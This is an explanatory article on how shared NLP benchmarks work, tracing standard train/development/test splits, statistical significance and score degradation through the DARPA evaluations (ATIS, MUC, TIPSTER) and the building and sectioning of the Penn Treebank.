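# Penn Treebank and SQuAD as shared benchmarks in natural language processing

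## What a shared benchmark is and how a standard split works

The Penn Treebank and SQuAD are two collections of English text that became benchmarks in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer programs to analyse, translate or produce human language. A benchmark is a task with fixed data and a fixed score, on which many groups compare their systems. The Penn Treebank, published in 1993, is a body of text with hand-corrected labels for the part of speech of each word and the grammatical structure of each sentence. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016, holds more than 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia, with their answers. SQuAD also had a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by their score on one test set.

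The practice is older than either dataset. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace it to Bell Labs in 1959, where Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. Highleyman mailed the data on punch cards to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs, who built a character recogniser from the writing of 40 people and tested it on the other 10. It got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, used the same split and reduced the error to 41.7%. Because both men used the same data and split, the improvement of about 18 points could not have come from easier handwriting. Perhaps fewer than twenty copies of the data ever circulated. Benchmarks became common only in the late 1980s, partly because DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded shared evaluations.

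### Systems that learn from annotated examples

Benchmarks with a training part suit statistical NLP, which draws on large bodies of text and on probability. Computational linguists long worked mostly with hand-written rules and symbols. In *New Trends in Natural Language Processing* (1994), Mitchell Marcus, who led the construction of the Penn Treebank, described a dramatic shift towards statistical methods within several years. *Statistical Natural Language Processing* (Callison-Burch and Osborne, 2003) defines the approach as one where a program constructs the model, wholly or in part, from annotated text, instead of a linguist constructing it by hand. Annotation means labels that people add to text, such as parts of speech, grammatical structure or correct answers.

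Their worked example is a customer's question to a shop, "Do you sell Apple laptops?" English grammar allows this to mean either "Do you stock laptops made by Apple?" or "Do you sell laptops to Apple?" A grammar that only lists the permitted rules gives no way to choose between them. A statistical grammar attaches a probability to each rule, for example 0.40 to a verb with one object and 0.05 to a verb with two, and multiplies the probabilities of all the rules that a reading needs. The result is 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the sensible reading and 4.725 × 10⁻⁷ for the odd one, so the program picks the sensible one.

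A toy grammar can use made-up probabilities, but a real system estimates them by counting. If a word occurs *N* times in the annotated text and the annotators marked it as a noun *n* of those times, the simplest estimate of the probability that it is a noun is *n*/*N*.

Systems based on counting tend to overfit, which means they fit peculiarities of particular data, so their scores overstate their performance on new data. Callison-Burch and Osborne give the extreme case of a grammar with one rule for each sentence in the annotated text, which would handle all of those sentences perfectly and fail on everything else. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give a milder case, a program they built that picks each word based on the previous three, using counts from Shakespeare's works. It produced "It cannot be but so", which is a line from *King John*. Only seven different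 words follow "It cannot be" in the works, so the program could do little except copy. Such a program would score very well if it were tested on those same works.

### Training, development and test sets

The remedy is to measure a system on text that was not used to build it. Suppose a shop has collected 1,000 sentences from customers' emails, and annotators have labelled each one as a complaint or not. A research group wants a program that labels new sentences the same way. The group randomly divides the 1,000 sentences into sets of 800, 100 and 100.

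The 800 sentences are the training set, the part of the data the system learns from. If "refund" occurs in 40 of them and 36 of those are complaints, the system will give a new sentence with that word a high probability of being a complaint.

One of the two sets of 100 sentences is the development set, also called the validation set, which the group uses to choose between versions of a system while building it. The group might run two versions on it, one that counts single words and one that counts pairs of words, then read through the mistakes, change something and run them again. It may do this as often as it likes, but the development score gradually stops being a fair measure, since the winning version wins partly because it happens to suit those 100 sentences.

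The remaining 100 sentences are the test set, which the group holds back to measure the finished system. Jurafsky and Martin advise running a system on it only once, or very few times, because checking the test score after each change and keeping the changes that raise it makes the score a less reliable measure, even if no test sentence enters the training set. Richard Duda and Peter Hart warned against this "training on the testing data" in a 1973 textbook, which Hardt and Recht quote.

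The size of each part is a compromise. A small test set may be unrepresentative by accident, but a larger one leaves fewer sentences for training. Jurafsky and Martin say the test set should be at least large enough to show a real difference between two systems. How the sentences are divided also matters. If one angry customer wrote 60 of the 1,000 sentences and a random division scatters them over all three parts, the program can score higher by learning that customer's phrasing. Bledsoe avoided this problem by dividing his characters by writer. The training and test data can also differ too much. In a collection of handwritten digits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high-school students. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference in kind between the data a system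 is trained on and the data it is later used on. The makers of MNIST, a well-known benchmark built from those digits, mixed the two groups before dividing them again.

A single group with little data can use cross-validation instead of choosing one division. It cuts the data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, repeats this until each part has served as the test set, and averages the ten scores. Most benchmarks use a simpler method, the standard split, which is a single division into training, development and test sets that a community has agreed to use. A newcomer can then compare a score with one published ten years earlier without rerunning the older system. However, any oddity in those 100 test sentences affects every result for as long as the split remains in use.

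If the finished program labels 90 of the 100 test sentences correctly, the group may expect it to label about nine in ten further sentences from the same inbox correctly. The score doesn't support the same expectation for another shop's inbox. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares benchmarks to psychological and educational tests, and argues that a score supports a conclusion about expected performance on a given problem only under suitable sampling conditions.

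### When two scores are comparable

Now a second group reports a score of 93. Whether its program is better depends on three things being the same.

The data must be the same, because another shop's customers may complain in plainer words. The split must also be the same, because a group that trained on 900 sentences and tested on a different 100 had more examples to learn from and a different test. Finally, the groups must use the same measure. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 test sentences are complaints. A program that labels every sentence "not a complaint" is right 90 times out of 100, as often as the first group's program, but its recall, the share of real complaints that it finds, is zero. Precision, the share of flagged sentences that really are complaints, can also mislead, since a program that correctly flags a single sentence has a precision of 100% even if it misses the other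 nine complaints. A precision of 93% therefore cannot be ranked against an accuracy of 90%. Even two scores on the same measure may not be comparable. Jurafsky and Martin point out that perplexity, a measure of how well a program predicts the next word, can be compared between two programs only if they use identical vocabularies.

People disagree about whether the test set must also be secret. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) argues that researchers who test their own methods on known data cannot produce a truly objective comparison. Moritz Hardt, in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, writes that statistical theory called for keeping test sets secret, but researchers put them on the internet, with surprisingly good results. Systems' rankings on one dataset have tended to hold on others, though their scores have not. His evidence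 comes largely from image recognition, so it does not settle the question for language.

### What the standard split leaves open

Two groups that use the same data, split and score can still compete on unequal terms, for example if one puts more effort into tuning. Most systems have settings that people choose before training, and they use the development set to compare the options. If each trial with randomly picked settings has a 10% chance of producing a program that scores 93 or more on the development set, a group that runs 3 trials has a 27% chance of finding such a program. A group that runs 30 trials with the same method has a 96% chance.

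*Show Your Work* (2019), by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, proposed that researchers publish a curve showing the development score to expect from the best of *n* trials, for each *n* up to the number they ran. Such curves showed that the method that looks best can change with the budget. Working backwards from published results, Dodge and colleagues found one comparison in which the older methods had received too small a budget, and estimated that another result had taken about 18 days of unreported graphics-processor time. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), by Tang, Lee and colleagues, proved that the formula behind the curves is biased and tends to give scores that are too low, and derived an unbiased one. This correction changes how to draw the curve but does not weaken the case for reporting the budget.

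A group with more computing power can train a larger program as well as run more trials, because the split fixes the 800 training sentences but not the size of the program or the number of machines used to train it. Hardt is sympathetic to the broader complaint that benchmarks serve the aims of industry and give large technology companies a structural advantage.

Outside data is even harder to control. The split does not stop a group from using a dictionary, or word counts from a century of newspapers. Today's large language models are trained on huge collections of web pages, and the evaluator usually does not know what those pages contained. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. He suggests giving every model the same further training on the task before testing, which would restore some of the equality that a common training set once provided.

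Then there is chance. For a score *s*, written as a fraction, on *n* test sentences, the usual estimate of the standard error, the typical size of the accidental part, is

√( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* ).

With *s* = 0.90 and *n* = 100, the standard error is 0.03, or 3 points. For the gap between a 90 and a 93, the standard error is about 3.9 points, so the gap would have to reach about 7.7 points to be statistically significant at the customary 95% level. This calculation treats the two scores as independent, but they are not, because both programs labelled the same sentences. A more sensitive test uses only the sentences that one program got right and the other got wrong. If there are nine of these and the better program is right on six, the evidence is still weak, because nine tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about half the time. With 10,000 test sentences, the standard errors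 would shrink to a tenth, and 3 points would be a clear difference.

Callison-Burch and Osborne noted in 2003 that NLP researchers did not often run tests of this kind. NIST recently applied a more elaborate statistical model to the results of 22 large language models on three benchmarks, and in many cases this model measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Chance can still affect results on a larger test set, because many systems start their training from random numbers, and two runs of the same program that fit the training data equally well can differ considerably on the test set.

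### Four ways a score can lose its meaning

A benchmark's scores can lose their meaning over time in four ways. Saturation occurs when the best systems score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. Adaptive overfitting occurs when earlier scores on the test set guide the design of later systems until those systems fit the test set better than they fit new data. Shortcuts are patterns in the data that lead to the right answer without the skill the benchmark was meant to measure. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test material. The histories of the Penn Treebank, SQuAD and their successors show which of these problems affected each benchmark.

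The ceiling can be lower than 100. If the annotators mislabelled three of the shop's test sentences, a program that is always right scores 97. The ceiling can also differ from the score that people get. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, leave human scores out of their definition of saturation because systems that have passed the human level may still differ measurably from one another. They also separate saturation from stagnation, in which the top systems are statistically indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling. A stagnant benchmark may become useful again when somebody finds a better method.

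New data helps to tell the other three apart. Suppose the shop's annotators label 100 new sentences from the same inbox. A program will tend to do worse on them if its designers relied on the old test set or if its training data included the old test sentences. A program that uses a shortcut may do just as well as before. If most complaints arrive through a web form that adds an order number, the presence of an order number will predict complaints in the new sentences too, and only emails from a shop without such a form will reveal the shortcut.

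Researchers have tested the effect of contamination directly by adding benchmark material to a model's training data. In the studies that *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews, the models stored the material and scored higher because of it. In one of these studies, the gain grew with the size of the model and the number of times the material was repeated.

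Some benchmarks now use the split itself to check whether a model has trained on the public questions. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of questions on Thai law, has a secret test set and a public validation set of 498 questions produced by the same method. The two sets ranked 13 models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation between 0.97 and 0.99. *NitiBench+* therefore counts a new model as having trained on the public questions if it does far better on them than on the secret ones. NIST has gone further and set up a programme that tests models in a closed environment, on data their developers have not seen.

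## The DARPA evaluations and the common task method

In the 1980s DARPA began to organise its speech and language research around shared tasks and data and agreed scores, an approach known as the common task method. Research in these fields was hard to fund at the time, largely because John Pierce, an engineer and research executive at Bell Labs, had twice attacked it.

### Pierce's attacks and the funding drought

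Pierce's first target was machine translation. He chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the president of the US National Academy of Sciences formed in April 1964. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. When Nelson (1967) covered the report for *Science*, only a few US institutions, including the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA, had translation projects. Hutchins (1996) wrote in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years, and that for years an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about".

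Pierce turned to speech recognition in 1969, in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" According to Furui (2015), a Japanese article of the same title, Pierce argued that people hear very little of what others say and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot, because they constantly guess at the words. A general-purpose speech recogniser would therefore need something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Pierce also called the research deceitful and a waste of money, and complained that it had produced no basic or certain knowledge. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition work for several years.

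### Funding on condition of a common test

Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, found a way to restart the funding. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, describes Wayne's emphasis on evaluation as protection against Pierce's charge of "glamour and deceit". Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, date the change to the mid-1980s and argue that no other kind of programme could have won funding then, at least in America. Mark Liberman of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data to researchers, dates DARPA's use of the common task method from 1987. Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, defines a common task by its formal measure, shared training data and open competition between approaches.

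In an earlier talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), Liberman said that the method began as an attempt to guard against fraud. Even honest researchers tend to choose sentences that work when they demonstrate their own system. Price, in *Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems* (1990), pointed out that developers can eventually make a system handle any finite number of test sentences. If a third party chooses new sentences, withholds the answers and marks every system with the same software, a high score is much stronger evidence that a system works. Price also wanted the marking to be automatic, so that nobody could influence the results "wittingly or unwittingly".

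A common test addressed Pierce's charge of deceit better than his complaint that the research produced no basic knowledge, because a system can do well on a test without anyone understanding why. Price conceded that numbers were not enough without insight into how the systems differed.

### The state of evaluation in 1988

Speech researchers had common tests before most researchers in language understanding did. NIST coordinated one called Resource Management, in which systems transcribed queries and commands that people read aloud. The queries and commands used a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

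In December 1988 about 50 people from universities, industry and government met in Pennsylvania to discuss how to evaluate programs that process language. Palmer and Finin, in *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* (1990), describe a field with few working systems, which did very different tasks using very different techniques. Researchers agreed little on training or test sets. Groups that tried to evaluate their own work often compared a system only with its earlier versions, which could show that the system had improved but not whether another group's approach was better.

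The participants discussed black-box evaluation, which considers only a system's output for a given input, and glass-box evaluation, which examines its internal workings. Researchers disagreed about how a program should represent the meaning of a sentence, so they had no agreed way to score those representations, but they could score the result of a practical task, such as an answer from a database. The participants thought that black-box tests were feasible for database questions and for extracting facts from short messages, but that systems for dialogue and general text understanding were not ready. Grammar was the best candidate for testing a single component, and the grammar group's plan became the Penn Treebank, which DARPA helped fund.

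Beth Sundheim of the Naval Ocean Systems Center brought a concrete proposal for evaluating systems on messages, with 100 messages for training and two test sets of 20 and 10. Hers was the only proposal with funding. The others lacked money for meetings and for adapting each group's system to the same subject, a shortage that Palmer and Finin call perennial.

### ATIS: questions about air travel

DARPA paid for a much more elaborate test, the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), in which programs had to answer spoken questions from a database of flights. Every program used the same copy of the database, which held schedules, fares and other facts from the *Official Airline Guide*.

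Charles Hemphill and colleagues at Texas Instruments collected the first questions. They gave volunteers a travel problem, such as planning a business trip to four cities for a client who enjoys flying on different kinds of aircraft. The volunteers believed they were talking to a computer, but two hidden people did its work. One typed the volunteer's words, which appeared on the volunteer's screen, and the other looked up the answer in the database. This method produced spontaneous speech and a draft answer to each question without requiring a working system.

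The organisers then excluded questions that had no single correct answer when taken alone. Some depended on an earlier question ("Which of them..."), and others were too vague ("Tell me about..."). The organisers also left out questions that the database could not answer, grossly ungrammatical ones, and questions from uncooperative volunteers.

Even the remaining questions were hard to mark. In *A Practical Methodology for the Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems* (1992), Boisen and Bates give the example of a request for direct flights from Boston to Dallas that serve meals. Two systems could give different answers, each correct by its own definitions, depending on whether a flight counts as direct when it stops in Chicago but passengers stay on board, and whether a snack counts as a meal. The research groups therefore agreed on about 60 "principles of interpretation", which defined, for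 example, what "mid-day" means and which cities count as near an airport. Boisen and Bates call agreement on meaning one of the hardest parts of the work.

At first the reference answer held only the minimum correct information, and the organisers did not penalise extra details, so a system could exploit the rule by returning everything it had about a flight. A row with an airline, flight number, departure and arrival times, cities and the word "snack" would count as correct whether the question was about the departure time or meals. The organisers responded by adding a maximum answer. For a question about an arrival time, a system had to give the flight's identifier and the arrival time, and could add the airline and flight number, but any mention of meals or fares made the answer wrong. The comparison software ignored the order of the columns and tried every way of matching the required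 columns to those in the system's answer.

The organisers first planned to report the percentage of correct answers, but decided that a wrong answer was worse than none. They let systems decline to answer, and counted a wrong answer as two errors and a missing one as one:

score = 100 − (2 × % wrong + % unanswered).

Suppose a system gets 70 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer the other 20. Its score is 70 minus 10, or 60. If it guesses at those 20 instead and gets five right, it has 75 correct answers, but its score falls to 50. A guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

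The first round of tests took place in June 1990, and others followed in February 1991 and February 1992. Price described the first as more a test of the mechanism than of the systems. It required results only on typed transcriptions, which the groups received a few days beforehand. Carnegie Mellon University was the only group that also reported results on speech.

Between rounds, the groups compared progress and a committee revised the rules. David Pallett of NIST chaired the committee, and most of its members came from the groups taking the test. The committee extended the method to some questions that depended on earlier ones, and NIST made the database, the questions and answers, and the comparison software available to others. Each round used questions that the systems had not seen, so a group gained little by fitting its system to the peculiarities of the previous test. But scores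 from 1990 and 1992 were not directly comparable, as they would have been if both rounds had used a standard split.

The tests were also small. Boisen and Bates calculated that on a test of 145 questions, a difference of more than 8 points between two scores was likely to be significant, but 8 points is the margin of error for a single score. Two independent scores would have to differ by about 11 points. Results also depended heavily on who was speaking. In February 1991 the system built by BBN, the company where Boisen and Bates worked, answered between 10% and 75% of each speaker's questions correctly, even when it received the words as text.

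### The Message Understanding Conferences and TIPSTER

The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) were the counterpart of ATIS for written text, and grew out of tests like the one Sundheim had proposed. A system read a text and filled in a form, called a template, with facts such as who had attacked whom. The organisers compared the system's entries with a correct template and calculated recall and precision. Wayne, in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991), lists Navy messages as the material for the second conference, in 1989, and news reports for the third, in 1991.

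Palmer and Finin observed that in the 1989 test, a system that handled 60% of the grammatical constructions in the messages, but was robust when it met the rest, could score higher than one that handled 80% only under ideal conditions. They thought this kind of scoring was appropriate for comparing finished products, but less useful to developers who needed to know where a system had gone wrong.

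TIPSTER was a larger programme on text, which several US government agencies planned together from 1989. Prange recalls in *Evaluation Driven Research* (1996) that government researchers on text had envied DARPA's speech programme and deliberately copied its method. TIPSTER funded work on finding relevant documents and extracting facts from them. Its participants took regular tests at the MUC conferences and at the Text Retrieval Conferences (TREC), which TIPSTER set up. By 1996 more than 100 institutions had taken part in at least one of these evaluations.

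Preparing the data took far more work than the sponsors had expected. The fifth MUC conference, for example, needed correct templates for news about business joint ventures and microchip manufacture, in both English and Japanese. The analysts struggled to stay consistent and were still preparing data while the research groups were building their systems. The organisers also scored the analysts on the tasks as they would a system, which gave TIPSTER an early human baseline.

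Prange was enthusiastic about the method but warned about the choice of measure. He told the old story of a man who loses his watch on one side of the street but looks for it on the other because the light is better there. Researchers will concentrate on whatever a test measures, so an easy but unsuitable measure can divert years of work from the real problem.

### What was left to learn from ATIS

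ATIS remained in use long after DARPA's tests ended, but later researchers mostly used it for two simpler tasks. In intent determination, a system classifies what the speaker wants, for example a flight or a fare. In slot filling, it labels the words that carry the details. In "American Airlines leaving Phoenix", it should label the first two words as an airline and the last as a departure city. These tasks are easier to score than the original task because a system no longer has to produce an answer from the database.

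By 2010, error rates on both tasks were below 5%. *What's Left to Be Understood in ATIS?* (Tur, Hakkani-Tür and Heck, 2010) examined the remaining errors and found that the test set still contained many kinds of example that did not occur in the training data. It concluded that ATIS was still useful, but recommended larger datasets with more complex tasks and more natural speech, partly to prevent researchers from tuning their systems too closely to ATIS. *Is ATIS Too Shallow to Go Deeper for Benchmarking Spoken Language Understanding* (Béchet and Raymond, 2018) found that ATIS was still the main benchmark for neural networks in this field, although their gains over older methods were rather limited. It traced about half of the remaining errors to faults in the annotation.

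Niu and Penn (2019), in *Rationally Reappraising ATIS-based Dialogue Systems*, tried to repair those faults. They judged 2.29% of the slot labels in the usual 893-utterance test set to be wrong. The best systems reported error rates of 1.2% to 6%, so the wrong labels could affect their ranking. Seven test utterances consisted of "What is" followed by a marker for an unknown word, sometimes with an "a" in between, and nobody could label them correctly without knowing the missing word.

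Niu and Penn then compared five neural systems with a grammar of hand-written rules. On the repaired test set, the grammar scored 95.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and the neural systems scored between 95.8 and 97.6. In a second test, Niu and Penn replaced names in the questions with others that had never appeared in the same role. Toronto, for example, appears in ATIS as a place of departure or arrival but never as a stopover, so they made it a stopover. The best neural system fell from 97.6 to 84.3 and the other four fell to between 91.9 and 93.6, while the grammar scored 92.9. The neural systems had partly learned which names tend to fill which slots, a shortcut that worked well on the original test set. A lead of a few points on ATIS was therefore weak evidence that a system understood requests better.

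### What the tests left out and what they made easier

Karen Sparck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had a more basic objection, which would apply even to a test set without errors. In *Automatic language and information processing* (2001), she argued that the DARPA evaluations measured systems apart from the people who would use them and the purposes they would serve. For example, the usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which counts the words that a system inserts, omits or gets wrong, relative to what the speaker said. But a traveller who is misheard can answer the system's next question and may still get the right flight after the same number of turns, in which case a lower word error rate would have made no difference to them.

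Scoring each question separately caused a related problem in ATIS. Suppose a traveller who wants to leave late in the day asks in passing about something else. A system that answers only the latest question can get full marks, even though one that remembers the traveller's main aim would be more useful.

Sparck Jones was harsher about the MUC tests, which she called "very artificial and very strange". Speech recognition has a natural goal, the words the speaker said, but which facts a program should extract from a news report depends on what somebody wants them for. If a report says that a group kidnapped an ambassador while complaining about the conduct of the ambassador's country, the reason could be recorded as the ambassador's nationality or official role. An analyst who just needs an alert may not care which, but a permanent database may need a precise entry.

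The organisers of ATIS already knew about some of these limits. Price wrote in 1990 that a common evaluation sometimes conflicted with good system design, and that the ATIS test ignored all dialogue beyond a single question and answer. She considered timing people as they completed a task, but noted that differences in skill between people could easily be larger than differences between systems, and that a person who had solved a travel problem with one system could not solve it afresh with another. Such a test would need many users or several equally hard problems. Sparck Jones accepted that testing with users was expensive. She also credited the DARPA tests with substantial improvements in speech recognition and agreed that they suited the early development of a technology. She objected that researchers had continued to rely on them after some of the technology was good enough to try with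 real users.

Liberman suggested in the AAAS talk that the most important benefits of the common task method may have been lower barriers to entry and faster scientific communication. A group could work on ATIS without hiring volunteers, building a database or negotiating the meaning of "meal". AT&T, which was not among the groups that Wayne listed as receiving funds, took part in DARPA's speech evaluations voluntarily. Prange describes ideas spreading through TIPSTER's workshops, which took place every six months. One group would explain a technique that had worked, and at the next workshop several others would report adding it to their own systems.

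This is good evidence that the method helped ideas to spread, although much of it comes from people who ran the programmes. Its effect on performance is less clear. Prange granted that some of the advances would have happened without TIPSTER, and Sparck Jones noted that computers had become more powerful over the same period. The method more clearly lowered barriers to entry, because the data remained available after the funding ended. Niu and Penn tested their grammar on questions that DARPA's groups had collected more than twenty years earlier, and Church suggests that shared tasks, now often with leaderboards, no longer need a sponsor like Wayne.

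## Building the Penn Treebank and dividing it into standard sections

The plan that the grammar group drew up at the 1988 workshop became a project at the University of Pennsylvania. A treebank is a collection of sentences whose grammatical structure annotators have marked as trees, with words forming phrases and phrases forming larger phrases. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes the first phase of the work, from 1989 to 1992. Annotators labelled the parts of speech in more than 4.5 million words of American English and marked the sentence structure in over half of that text.

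The two largest parts of the text were 3.07 million words of Dow Jones newswire stories and 1.17 million words from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American prose from the 1960s. The rest included Department of Energy abstracts, Department of Agriculture bulletins on planting flowers and canning vegetables, IBM computer manuals, chapters by Mark Twain and Willa Cather, about 20,000 words of ATIS questions, and about 112,000 words from the training material for the third MUC conference. Marcus and his co-authors acknowledged that this was more an opportunistic collection than a carefully designed sample.

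The benchmark came from the newswire part, which contains about a million words published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1989, labelled with parts of speech and sentence structure. A score on the benchmark therefore describes performance on text from one newspaper in one year. According to the *Treebank-3* catalogue entry (Marcus, Santorini and colleagues, 1999), the project selected 2,499 stories from a three-year collection of 98,732.

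### One sentence, tagged and bracketed

One sentence in the *Journal* begins "Battle-tested industrial managers here always buck up nervous newcomers". Each of these nine words has a part-of-speech label, or tag:

| Word | Correct tag | Meaning of the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Battle-tested | JJ | adjective |
| industrial | JJ | adjective |
| managers | NNS | plural noun |
| here | RB | adverb |
| always | RB | adverb |
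| buck | VBP | present-tense verb in any form but the third person singular |
| up | RP | particle |
| nervous | JJ | adjective |
| newcomers | NNS | plural noun |

The bracketed version groups the same words into a clause (S), noun phrases (NP) and a verb phrase (VP):

```
(S (NP Battle-tested industrial managers here)
   always
   (VP buck up
       (NP nervous newcomers)))
```

A program made a first attempt at the annotation, and a person corrected it. For the part-of-speech tags, the program was at first PARTS, a statistical tagger that Kenneth Church had developed at AT&T Bell Labs. In one sentence, the program tagged "Battle-tested" as a proper noun, "buck" as the base form of a verb and "up" as a preposition. The annotator moved a cursor to each wrong tag and typed the right one. PARTS mistagged 3% to 5% of words using its own tags, and converting these to the Penn tags added about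 4 percentage points to the error rate, because the Penn tags made some distinctions that PARTS did not. The project later switched to taggers designed for the Penn tags, which had error rates of 2% to 6%.

Fidditch, a parser by Donald Hindle, produced the first draft of each sentence's grammatical structure. It gave exactly one analysis per sentence and left a phrase unattached when it could not determine with certainty where the phrase belonged. In the example, it left "here" and "always" unattached and treated "up nervous newcomers" as a prepositional phrase, like "up the hill". The annotators' main job was to join the unattached pieces using a mouse.

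Sometimes even a person cannot tell where a phrase belongs. The same sentence later mentions a boatload of samurai warriors "blown ashore 375 years ago", and the quoted phrase could describe either the boatload or the warriors without changing the meaning. Annotators did not have to make arbitrary decisions. They could attach such a phrase in the likelier place and add a marker in the other, give a word two tags, or label a phrase X if they did not know its type. However, the usual way of scoring parsers ignores the extra marker, so a parser that attaches the phrase in the other place loses marks for an equally good answer.

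### The annotation experiment

Marcus and his co-authors tested this two-stage method at the start of the project. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics worked on eight 2,000-word samples from the Brown Corpus, two from each of four genres. Each annotator tagged four samples by hand and then corrected the program's tags on the other four.

Correcting automatically assigned tags took an average of 20 minutes per 1,000 words, compared with 44 minutes for tagging by hand. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 4.1% of words when correcting and 7.2% when tagging by hand. Much of the disagreement in the corrected samples came from one text that repeatedly used a symbol for chemical and other formulas. The guidelines did not cover this symbol. Without that text, the disagreement rate for correcting fell to about 3.5%.

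Two annotators who correct the same program's output may agree because they overlook the same mistakes, so the experimenters also compared the tags with a carefully corrected reference version. The annotators differed from it on 4.0% of words when correcting the program's tags and 5.4% when tagging by hand.

The design of the experiment favoured correcting in several ways. The annotators had practised correcting for 15 hours and tagging by hand for only six, and they always did the correcting last. PARTS had also been trained on the Brown Corpus, the source of all eight samples, so its first attempts may have been better than they would be on new text. The reference version was also a revision of the Brown Corpus tags. The saving in time is so large that it is probably real despite these flaws, but the smaller difference in accuracy is less certain.

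The project used the two-stage method throughout. Annotators working 15 hours a week learned to correct tags in under a month, and could then handle more than 3,000 words an hour. Marcus and his co-authors estimated that about 3% of the tags in the whole corpus were still wrong. For the literary chapters and the farm bulletins, two annotators each corrected the tags and the project then resolved their differences, which brought the error rate well below 1%. The newspaper text was not corrected twice in this way. This mattered once taggers approached 97% accuracy, because their error rate was then close to the estimated error rate of the corpus itself.

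### Choices that limit what a score means

The Penn Treebank had 36 tags, plus 12 for punctuation and currency symbols, compared with 87 simple tags in the Brown Corpus. Marcus and his co-authors wanted a short list because statistical programs need enough examples of each tag, and because annotators are likely to be more consistent with fewer tags. Some of the lost distinctions are easy to recover from the word itself. Brown had special tags for the forms of "be", "do" and "have", while the Penn Treebank tagged them like other verbs. Others can be recovered only from the structure of the sentence. "Before" is a preposition in "before lunch" and a conjunction in "before we ate", but its Penn tag is IN in both cases. A tagger is not penalized for failing to distinguish the two, so accuracy measured with Penn tags is not comparable with accuracy measured with Brown tags.

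Even with 36 tags, annotators needed about 30 pages of rules. Santorini's *Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project* (1990) told them, for example, to tag "about" as an adverb when it means "approximately". Annotators were still inconsistent. In *A Maximum Entropy Model for Part-Of-Speech Tagging* (1996), Ratnaparkhi found that the proportion of adverb and preposition tags for "about" changed precisely where one annotator's articles ended and another's began. A tagger would partly have to predict who had corrected the article to score well on such a word.

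Bracketing was much slower than tagging, and speed largely determined how much structure the annotators marked. In another early experiment, they corrected Fidditch's full output at about 375 words an hour after three weeks and 475 after six. Using a simpler, "skeletal" structure raised their speed by 100 to 200 words an hour, so the project adopted it. Among other simplifications, the annotators left most noun phrases flat. *The Penn Treebank*, a later overview of the project by Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, gives an example containing "Air Force contract", in which no bracket groups "Air" with "Force". A parser that adds this bracket gets no credit for it and may score lower.

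The annotators also did not have to distinguish a verb's arguments from its adjuncts. Arguments are phrases that the verb requires, such as "on the table" in "She put the book on the table", while adjuncts are optional, such as "on the train" in "She read the book on the train". The annotators could not make this distinction consistently in real text, and letting them ignore unclear cases raised their speed by another 150 to 200 words an hour. A parser can therefore get a perfect score without identifying which phrases a verb requires.

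After three or four months of practice, annotators corrected between 750 and well over 1,000 words an hour. They could also proofread corrected text at about 4,000 words an hour, but at that speed they caught only gross errors and had no time to check details such as where every prepositional phrase was attached. By the end of the first phase, only the Brown Corpus had been proofread this way, while the newspaper text had been corrected once. A parser's attachment of a prepositional phrase may therefore be correct even when it differs from the treebank's.

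### How each task got its own split

The 1993 paper mentions comparing parsers as one use for annotated text, but it does not divide the corpus into training, development and test sets. The *Wall Street Journal* articles came in 25 sections, numbered 00 to 24, and researchers on each task chose their own division.

At first, even people working on the same task used different data. Jason Eisner, a student at Pennsylvania, prepared his own selection of *Journal* sentences for the parser he published in 1996. To compare it with a parser by Michael Collins from the same year, he needed Collins to run that parser on his data. Collins did so, and Eisner's *An Empirical Comparison of Probability Models for Dependency Grammar* reports that the two parsers were about equally accurate.

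The standard split for parsing goes back to David Magerman of BBN. In *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing* (1995), he trained a parser on sections 02 to 21, about 40,000 sentences, and tested it on section 00. He kept sections 00 and 01 out of the training set because a separate project on coreference, the question of which expressions refer to the same thing, had annotated both sections and was using part of them as test data. Training the parser on them would have given an unfair advantage to coreference systems that relied on parsing.

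Magerman reserved sections 01, 22, 23 and 24 for later tests, and parsing researchers soon settled on section 23. In 1997, Collins's *Three Generative, Lexicalised Models for Statistical Parsing* used sections 02 to 21 for training and the 2,416 sentences of section 23 for testing. It also listed results for Magerman's parser and Collins's earlier parser on the same sentences. *Automatic Prediction of the Performance of Every Parser* (2024) still uses the same sections. Researchers agreed less on a development set. Many used section 22, but others used section 00 or 24.

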